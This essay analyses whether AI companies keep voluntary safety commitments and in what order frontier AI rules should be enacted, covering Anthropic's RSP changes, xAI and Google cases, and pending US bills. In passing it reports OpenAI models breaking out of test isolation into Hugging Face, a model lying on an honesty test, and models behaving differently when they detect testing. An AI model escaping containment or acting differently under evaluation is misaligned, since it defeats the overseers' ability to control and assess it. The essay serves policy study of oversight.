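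### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, it split the promise to protect model weights into cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

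OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on the commitment about AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Half of them got credit automatically because they don't make models that produce sound or images. The other eight still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

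The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% is consistent with their other figures. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three requirements, so the other five could have met at most two each, or 10 of the 48 in total (21%).

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without getting credit for it. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, but that doesn't explain why eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, since these rewards work only if outsiders know about them.

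The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months what they have done about each promise and whether they would have done it without the promise.

### What has happened to companies' own frameworks

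Much of the evidence since then comes from Anthropic's own documents and from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher describes that case and several others for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list is weak evidence of how many promises companies keep.

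xAI met the Seoul deadline only with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller framework in August 2025, six months late. According to Gallagher, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%.

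Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update makes a model materially more capable. In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a safety document. Gallagher suspects the updated Deep Think had run on this model from the start, which would mean Google published the document a week late.

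Anthropic has left the fullest record, because it keeps a public log of changes to the RSP. In that log, Anthropic (2026) describes these changes, among others:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Evaluations every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Described as a minor revision |
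| February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause | See below |
| May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To better match the danger |

The February 2026 rewrite was the most controversial. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy required safeguards at each level of capability, meant to keep risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it was supposed to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The new policy replaced this promise with public safety goals, regular risk reports, and outside review of some of them.

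Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

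Anthropic said more directly, in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

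### Three explanations

Disillusion, competition and crowding out could each lead a company to drop safety promises, but the pattern would differ. For example, a lab might promise to file a quarterly safety form that nobody reads, withhold new models until its security meets a high standard, and run thorough tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. A law might then require a basic version of those tests.

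If disillusion is the cause, staff neglect the form first because they think it is pointless. They then take the other two promises less seriously, even though those are useful. This is the regulatory theater argument applied to a company's own rules.

Competition would first affect the promise to withhold models, because keeping that promise hurts a company most when rivals are about to release theirs. The form could survive for years, since keeping it places almost no burden on the company.

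Under the crowding-out theory, the lab would cut its biological tests to the legal minimum once the law takes effect, because staff would no longer see the extra tests as their own concern.

### Is it disillusion?

The order of events at Anthropic could suggest disillusionment. In October 2024, the company reported several minor failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. The policy also called for a sixfold safety margin, but the evaluations in one area weren't explicitly designed to provide it. Anthropic said it had no technique that could measure the margin with confidence, so staff had reason to think this requirement was empty. Sixteen months later, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

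But in between, in May 2025, Anthropic kept its promise to introduce the stricter safeguards the RSP required, including costly classifiers for biological weapons. If contempt for the safety margin had extended to the rest of the policy, this would have been an obvious promise to neglect. Anthropic says the RSP made it develop stronger safeguards than it would have otherwise.

xAI's placeholders and its quick exception for a coding model also look like the work of people who thought the framework was empty. However, they may never have believed in it. Disillusion requires people to have cared about a promise before a bad experience changed their minds, and nothing in xAI's record shows that they did.

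One result in the White House scores fits disillusion better than competition. Companies had promised to support initiatives that help citizens understand AI, which would cost them very little, yet none of the 16 had published evidence that satisfied the researchers. Staff may have dismissed this promise as public relations. But the promise was vague, so companies may have done things they thought counted and the researchers didn't.

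The best evidence would come from asking engineers which of their company's safety promises they think achieve something, then tracking for several years whether the company keeps them. No lab seems to have published such a survey. Without one, we can't tell whether staff thought a promise was useless before it was neglected or only said so afterward.

The rewrite disillusioned people outside the company. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all labs' safety commitments worthless. If other companies conclude that breaking a promise has few consequences, one company's decision could weaken promises across the industry.

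### Is it competition?

Competition explains why Anthropic kept its pause promise for more than two years and then dropped it. At first, keeping it required no sacrifice because no model was near the thresholds. As models approached them, Anthropic faced the possibility of stopping for an unknown period, perhaps years, while its rivals continued. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher.

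The same pressure can distort how a company assesses its own models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company gave in.

Later events are consistent with his account. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds, which concerns AI research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement, which appeared in a document for investors and was based on expected progress rather than on what current models had done. Anthropic might have found this harder to say if meeting the threshold had obliged it to pause. But companies are legally liable for misleading investors, which is a good reason to be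 candid in such a document whatever the RSP requires.

Anthropic's revision of May 2025 also fits this pattern. The company stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first put the stricter safeguards into effect, so it narrowed the requirement just as meeting it would have started to take money and effort. The timing doesn't prove a commercial motive, since people often discover that a standard is impractical only when they try to meet it.

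The training delay in November 2026 is the clearest problem for a simple version of the explanation. A company under strong competitive pressure shouldn't hold back its next model when no law or promise requires it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

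But competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies become more interested in the practice when they lose candidates over it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't expect it to do much damage, though they may also have been reacting to other news. And Anthropic chose this delay, which was only six weeks long, although it said it might extend it, whereas the old promise could have forced it to stop for years.

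So a company may keep a promise as long as the benefits to its reputation and recruiting outweigh the burden of keeping it. This version is more plausible, but it could explain almost any decision after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to estimate the benefits and burden of each promise before the company decides whether to keep it.

Amodei's proposals give some idea of how much competition matters. He wants companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help develop its successor. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Anthropic is therefore willing to accept alone only about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it thinks the whole industry should accept, though some of the gap may be because this is a trial.

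### Is it crowding out?

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 began requiring safety frameworks on January 1, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had also written a much thinner framework to comply with the law instead of submitting the RSP. Anthropic appears to have cut back to the legal minimum once the law set one.

But crowding out should reduce effort on the things the law covers, and Anthropic did the opposite. It cut back its commitment to pause, which SB 53 doesn't require. The law does require companies to publish information about risks, and there Anthropic increased its effort, promising detailed reports every three to six months and public safety goals that go well beyond the legal requirements.

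The risk of fines better explains why Anthropic's framework is thin. California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, so Anthropic had reason to promise little in it, however much its engineers cared about safety.

The White House commitments could also make crowding out appear to have happened when it hasn't. Companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A company that stops then is doing what it said it would, and its motivation may not have changed.

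A voluntary White House accord may allow a better test. Six AI companies signed it in September 2026, agreeing to terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it becomes binding, researchers could compare how thorough the companies' audits are before and after. A fall to the legal minimum would suggest crowding out, especially if the engineers who prepare for the audits said they had come to care less about them.

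### What we can and can't infer

Competition is the best supported of the three explanations, partly because Anthropic cited it. Little evidence suggests that disillusionment with useless promises spread to useful ones, but nobody has looked for it inside the companies, and a public log wouldn't show careless work.

The February 2026 rewrite fits all three explanations to some degree, since Anthropic had lost confidence in its thresholds, its rivals were moving fast, and a new law had just taken effect. Promises for which the explanations predict different outcomes would be more informative. Disillusion should lead labs to drop a promise early if it is easy to keep but widely thought useless, and to keep a burdensome promise that staff respect. Competition should have the opposite effect. If labs recorded how burdensome each promise is and what staff think of it, a few years of lapses could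 show which explanation is closer to the truth.

### Advice for a lab

A lab should make fewer promises and tie each one to a stated risk. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise and suited to the company that makes them. The White House commitments, by contrast, asked companies that don't make images to mark their images, and asked some that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights. A promise such as "We will test each model for help with biological weapons before release, because a novice could use it to make one" gives an engineer a reason to do the test properly and lets her say when that reason no longer applies. Even if disillusion with empty promises never spreads to other commitments, keeping them takes time from useful work.

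The lab should also separate what it will do alone from what it would do only if its rivals did the same, as Anthropic's new policy does. Such promises are less impressive, but the lab is less likely to break them under competitive pressure.

When a promise turns out to be useless, the lab should drop it openly and explain why. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original text of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal was to build a method for finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its public bounty program. Anthropic says it finished this in October 2026, before the deadline of January 1, 2027, and anyone can compare the result with the original wording. Openness also helps staff, who might suspect that other procedures don't matter if one disappears without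 explanation.

Engineers need a way to challenge a procedure without skipping it. Since early 2026, Anthropic employees have been able to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. This helps someone who thinks the company is doing too little, but an engineer who thinks a test is pointless needs a similar route. She could write down which risk the test is meant to reduce and why it doesn't. Someone outside her team would have to answer within two weeks, and she would keep running the test until then. Either the test would be dropped, saving everyone time, or she would learn what it is for. Without this route, she might quietly do something else instead, like the employees who put passwords on files when the official encryption got in their way.

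Outsiders should check whether the lab keeps its promises. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how this can work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July 2026 had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it.

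Gallagher points out that an audit is of little use if the standard is weak, since a company could write an easy framework and then pass an audit against it. She compares this with accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies. A lab could move toward independent standards now by letting outside reviewers comment on a promise before the lab adopts or removes it.

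### Pruning or weakening?

Companies could use this advice to justify abandoning promises that have become burdensome. Any company can call an inconvenient safeguard useless, and it knows more about the safeguard than its critics do. Anthropic presented its rewrite as making its commitments more realistic, but critics saw it as a broken promise.

One way to tell whether a company has weakened its policy or only dropped a useless promise is to check whether the new text allows it to do something dangerous that the old text forbade. If so, the company has weakened its policy, even if it had good reasons.

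By this test, removing the goal about weapons classifiers was pruning, because Anthropic had already built the method the goal called for. Excluding sophisticated insiders from the security standard weakened it, because the company could then meet it with less protection against theft by its own staff. Dropping the promise to pause was a much larger weakening. Lengthening the interval between evaluations was a small weakening, because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for three more months. Anthropic argued that less hurried tests would be better, which outsiders could check by comparing the tests from before and after the change.

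The test can't detect when a company keeps the text of a commitment but interprets it more loosely, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model. It also doesn't show how a company will act after dropping a commitment, since Anthropic delayed training after it had given up its promise to pause. Reviewers would have to look at companies' decisions as well as their documents.

Weakening a commitment can still be the right choice if the safeguard is impossible or if the effort would reduce more risk elsewhere. The company should then say that it is accepting more risk, estimate how much, and show where the time and money went. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to describe the gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. If those gaps grow while the company says it is only removing unnecessary requirements, outsiders will have good reason to doubt it.

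## In what order frontier AI safety rules should come

Lawmakers have more reason than labs to get the order right the first time, because repealing a useless law may take years, while a lab can drop a useless promise whenever it likes. Much depends on the fifth premise, that penalties and the skills companies gain from an early rule don't outweigh the contempt it causes. Nobody has measured this at AI companies. We can still ask what an early, weak rule does besides changing attitudes, and how much harm contempt would have to do to cancel the benefits.

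### What an early rule leaves behind

A law could make AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results, but let them release the models whatever the tests find. The companies would hire people who can run the tests, and the agency would hire people who can read the reports. If a later law made release depend on passing, both would already have trained staff and several years of results to compare. Dickens suggests that even a standards body with no power over companies could help by working out which rules would reduce the serious risks.

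Researchers who study climate policy call this kind of planning "sequencing". In a 2018 article, Michael Pahle and colleagues used Germany and California to show how early policies can remove obstacles to stricter ones. Subsidies for renewable energy, for example, made it cheaper and created companies that gained from stricter climate rules. Compulsory safety tests could similarly create a testing industry that lobbies for stronger AI law, though the same industry would defend its tests even if they turned out to be useless. Because Germany and California both went on to adopt strict policies, their cases don't show how often early policies fail to lead to stricter ones.

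Skills that companies learn under an early rule carry over only if the serious rule requires them. If companies can satisfy the early rule with a form, they get practice in filling in forms, so *G*, the allowance for penalties and inherited skills, would have to come almost entirely from penalties.

An early rule may also make a stronger one less likely to pass. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on support for a carbon tax. People supported the tax less when the researchers also presented a milder policy of enrolling households in green electricity by default. This happened even among people involved in policymaking. The researchers think the mild policy gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. They could remove the effect by disclosing how little the mild policy would achieve and making the tax seem less costly. But participants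 considered both policies at once, so the results don't show what happens years after a weak measure becomes law.

The opposite effect is also possible, because people who agree to a small request may become more willing to agree to a large one. Dickens cites a 1983 review of experiments on this "foot-in-the-door" effect, which found mixed results, some of them the opposite of what the effect predicts. He can think of weak regulations that were followed by strong ones and others that led to nothing. Where strong regulations did follow, a change in public attitudes may have produced both.

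AI safety advocates raised this worry in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress and could forestall stronger regulation. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). We can't test Hashim's prediction on a bill that hasn't passed.

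A weak federal law can also block stronger state rules by overriding them, which is called preemption. This effect doesn't depend on what people think of the law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

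### How a weak rule can shift the work

A weak rule can also reduce safety by changing which company does the safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. One company, the generalist, makes a general-purpose AI model. Another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. The simplest version has five steps:

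1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the product to safety level *g*, at a cost of *g*².
4. The specialist raises it to a final level *f*, at a cost of (*f* − *g*)², or walks away, in which case neither company earns anything.
5. The product brings in revenue of *f*, since customers pay more for safer products.

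Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.5, because any further improvement would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below what the two companies were already achieving. This makes the product less safe, because the generalist can stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. Doing all the work costs the specialist 0.49², or 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit.

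| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the generalist | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

With equal shares, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. The worst minimum is just above 0.375 and reduces the product's safety by a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as before, while a minimum slightly above 0.5 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. With a minimum of 0.49, the generalist takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the work, but the product's safety still ends up at 0.49. They prove that as long as both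 companies get some of the revenue, some weak minimum that applies only to the specialist will backfire.

The last column shows why companies might want regulation. When both companies face demanding requirements, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more than they did without any rule.

In this backfire, the generalist spends less because the law makes another company spend more. Legitimacy isn't involved, because both companies obey the rule exactly and neither has any opinion of the regulator. In the formula for contempt, *L* would be zero. Explaining the rule better wouldn't help, but the harm would end as soon as the legislature extended the rule to the generalist.

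In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule of this kind to one that requires restaurants to inspect all their ingredients but requires nothing of their suppliers. He stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, the generalist invests nothing in safety, so a weak rule can't make it invest less. Most frontier safety obligations apply to the companies that make AI models, so the warning is more relevant to laws that regulate only the businesses that use them.

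### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a serious AI rule, due in a few years, would prevent 100 units of harm if every company fully complied. A weak rule passed now would prevent 3 units. It would also build skills that raise compliance with the serious rule by 2 percentage points, which would prevent another 2 units.

There is a 50% chance that the people who carry out the weak rule will see it as theater. If they do, compliance with the serious rule falls by *d*, written as a fraction. This is the product *L* × *s* × *t* × *c* from the earlier formula. The expected value of the weak rule is then

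3 + 2 − 0.5 × 100*d* = 5 − 50*d*.

The weak rule does more harm than good only if *d* is above 0.10, a fall of 10 percentage points. The earlier rough estimate, based on the traffic-light game with each of the three shares at one half, was a fall of about 1 to 2.5 points. At that estimate, the weak rule is still worth at least 3.75 units. With the same shares, people's willingness would have to drop by 80 points to produce a 10-point fall, four times the game's upper estimate of 20.

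A small political effect could do more damage. If 80% compliance with the serious rule prevents 80 units of harm, the weak rule loses its whole 5-unit advantage by lowering the serious rule's chance of passing by about 6 percentage points. If the serious rule prevents those 80 units evenly over ten years, delaying it by seven and a half months would also cancel the 5-unit advantage. On these numbers, lawmakers should worry less about contempt among engineers than about a weak rule that reassures voters or uses up Congress's time.

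### When the least careful company matters most

The example assumes that harm depends on average compliance. This is reasonable for hiring discrimination, because each employer harms its own applicants, but less reasonable for a catastrophe. If one company releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the other companies' compliance may prevent very little of the harm.

Suppose there are five companies, each of which would comply at a rate of 80%, and that harm depends only on the one that complies least. If the weak rule looks like theater, one company's compliance falls by 12 points and the others don't react. Average compliance falls by only 2.4 points, so by the earlier calculation the weak rule is still worth 3.8 units. But the lowest compliance falls by 12 points, which makes the value

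5 − 50 × 0.12 = −1.

The weak rule now does more harm than good, even though four of the five companies did not react badly to it. A bad reaction from at least one company is also more likely than a bad reaction from all five. If the companies react independently and each has a 13% chance of reacting badly, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will.

Skills can matter more in this case too. Suppose one company starts at 60% compliance because it has hardly any safety staff, while the other four start at 80%. The weak rule makes it hire some, which raises its compliance by 10 points and leaves the others unchanged. Average compliance still rises by only 2 points, but the weak rule is now worth 13 units before subtracting any harm from contempt. It would do net harm only if contempt cut that company's compliance by more than 26 points.

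The best order depends on why the least careful company is careless. If it lacks skills, an early rule could help a lot. If its leaders already think safety law is a sham, an early sham rule could make them more careless, and the serious rule would then need penalties large enough to change that company's behavior.

### Information duties first

One option is to make companies publish or report information about their models first and impose limits later. US states have largely done this. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader frontier safety bill, in 2024. State bills shifted away from liability and toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over the bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS sees an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

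This order can give lawmakers the facts they need to write a serious rule that works. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office and the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Officials writing rules for isolating models during tests need to know how those models got out. Dickens points out that test results could also be inputs to a later law that makes companies shut down models that meet certain criteria.

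The main objection is that the information may go unused. A report that no official acts on is theater in practice, and it may still reassure the public. The information can also be wrong. Dickens worries that tests fail when a model can tell it is being tested, and that incident reports depend on luck, because an incident may go undetected or happen too late. He also doesn't see what requiring companies to announce large training runs in advance would achieve on its own, though a later law limiting training would need those announcements.

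Before passing a requirement to report information, lawmakers should name the decision the information will help someone make. Engineers have a reason to test carefully if they know the agency will use their results to set the release standard. If nobody can name such a decision, the legislature should probably leave the requirement out.

### Serious duties first, for a few companies

A legislature could begin with a duty that directly prevents harm, such as outside testing that can block a model's release, and apply it only to the companies with the most capable models. Engineers would then encounter a rule with an obvious purpose before any pointless ones.

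The duty is also practical because it applies to so few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that at this scale the government could test models itself, faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. If each lab had eight models a year to test, each test took six people six weeks, and each evaluator worked 45 weeks a year, the government would need 32 evaluators. With 50 labs it would need 320 and would have trouble finding that many.

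Companies may welcome a rule that applies to all of them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research on why companies race to build technology they think is dangerous. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe the others caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. A common rule reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. It helps most where harm depends on the least careful company, because that company can't opt out.

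The main objection is that the government may not be ready. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would do much of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement to pass an assessment before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. An agency with too few evaluators would have to hold up safe models or approve models it had barely examined. Approving barely examined models would be theater, and it would be worse than having no rule if customers took approval as proof of safety.

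Choosing the few companies is also hard. Laws often use training computation as a stand-in for danger, but newer models that reason at length before answering have weakened the link between the two. Some proposals instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. Either way, the least careful company could be just below the threshold.

### Duties that start when a condition is met

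A law can also set out a serious duty now that takes effect when some condition is met, most naturally when models have become dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would come with required safeguards. The agencies would publish them within six months.

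With a capability trigger like this, a company has to carry out a safeguard only once it has a model that needs it, so the safeguard should seldom seem pointless. But someone has to decide when a model has reached a level. Anthropic found this hard under its own policy, and a company that faces expensive safeguards has a reason to conclude that its model falls just short. Independent examiners would help, so the framework would place them inside the companies.

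O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose a different condition, that AI itself has made compliance cheap. They expect AI systems to take over much of the work of testing models, watching for incidents and writing reports. A law with an "automatability trigger" would take effect only once AI systems can do this. The two generally disagree about how much regulation AI needs, and they offer the idea partly as a compromise.

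Their sample law would fine anyone who, without authorization, exports a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train. Human experts now do most of the work of testing for such abilities, which a small company may not be able to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists that

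- is wrong about no more than 1% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones,
- costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every company on fair terms, and
- produces a summary that people can easily check.

The dollar amounts and percentages are placeholders for lawmakers to change. At its best, this design caps the cost for every company, whereas a size threshold spares only small ones. It also gives software developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools.

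The main objection, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may arrive before cheap tests for them, in which case the law would not apply when it was most needed. They also note that AI can't reduce the cost of some duties, such as guarding a data center or waiting six months before releasing a model's weights.

Making compliance easy doesn't prevent theater either. An automated report that nobody reads takes less of an engineer's time than a handwritten one, but it is just as useless. Even an accurate test could lose people's respect. Suppose companies run it on 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the 990 safe ones, so half of its warnings would be false. That is far better than most drug alerts, but companies would still need the readable summary to work out which warnings were correct.

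Lawmakers could reduce the risk of starting too late by adding other triggers. For instance, the duty could begin when the cheap test exists, when any model reaches a stated hazard level, or on January 1, 2028, whichever comes first.

### Waiting

The last option is to pass nothing until the danger is clearer. Engineers would have no rule to resent, and the legislature could learn from other countries' mistakes. O'Keefe and Frazier describe the worry that early rules could entrench today's companies and commit the whole field to one technical approach. A rule that companies find too expensive now may also become affordable. Complying with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan turned out to be much cheaper than officials first estimated, largely because the price of renewable energy fell. But the costs fell after the government had issued the rule, so the example also weakens the case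 for waiting.

If lawmakers wait, no rule may be ready when it is needed, because a legislature can't pass a good law on demand. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Congress might move faster after an accident, but it would be writing rules out of fear, which is how much security theater begins.

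AI may also change faster than Congress can act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a fear that AI could start training more powerful successors without human help, perhaps as early as summer 2027. Such forecasts are uncertain, but if this one is even roughly right, a legislature that waits for proof of danger could have only months to pass a law, hire inspectors and write standards.

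Waiting makes the most sense for detailed technical requirements, which go out of date quickly. It makes the least sense for hiring evaluators and giving someone the power to stop a dangerous release, since both take time and will be useful whatever the dangers turn out to be.

### The bills before Congress

As of December 2026, three main bills on frontier AI are before Congress, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

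| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

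The FRONTIER Act comes closest to putting information first. Its July version based developers' duties on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explained that this version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's November revision sets a federal minimum instead, and none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This removes the most direct way a weak federal law could do harm, since California could still pass stronger rules if the FRONTIER Act turned out to be theater.

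Without binding standards, auditors may have little to check a company against except its own promises. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring them early could build the auditing skills that the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on. But if auditors start before anyone has decided what a safe model is, they may just produce reassuring reports.

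The MONITOR Act puts a serious duty first. It would give the regulator the most work, because every advanced model would need approval. If Congress passed it without enough money for staff, officials would face pressure to approve models they hadn't properly examined.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models do to others. The bill's biggest problem is that most measures would start only 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about a year after the earliest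 date when some people fear self-improving AI could arrive.

Congress could use that gap by staging the duties within a single law. In the first few months, government evaluators could enter the companies with the power to run tests and read results, but not to set release standards. They would learn on the same models they would later judge. The standards could take effect once enough evaluators were in place, and within 18 months at the latest. The emergency power would be available until then.

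A staged law also reduces the political risk of a weak start. If Congress passes only an information law, supporters of a serious rule have to win a second vote, which a satisfied public may not demand. Putting both stages in the same law means opponents need a second vote to stop or delay the serious rule. They may still win it. The EU, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk systems days before they were due to apply.

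The best choice also depends on what can pass. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. A weaker bill that becomes law could prevent more harm than a strong one that doesn't, provided it leaves room for the strong one later. Supporting a weak bill doesn't take effort away from a stronger one if no stronger bill is competing with it, as Dickens says of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2026, stronger bills are competing in Congress, so time spent on one of the three may be taken from another.

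### Reasons, expiry dates, review and removal

Whatever order lawmakers choose, they can make people less likely to see a rule as theater. The easiest step is to state in the law which risk each duty is meant to reduce and who will use the results, since giving a rule even a small purpose raised compliance in the traffic-light game. The stated reason has to be true, and the agency should report each year on what it did with the information.

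An expiry date forces a legislature to check whether a duty is worth keeping. This suits information duties. For example, a law could end a reporting requirement after three years unless the agency can point to a decision that the reports changed. Serious duties should continue until lawmakers vote to end them. Otherwise, a deadlocked Congress could let a release standard lapse by doing nothing, and companies might put off spending money to comply with a rule that was about to expire. Preemption is the clearest case for an expiry date. The three-year expiry in the June draft would have limited the harm from a weak federal law, although three years is a long time in AI.

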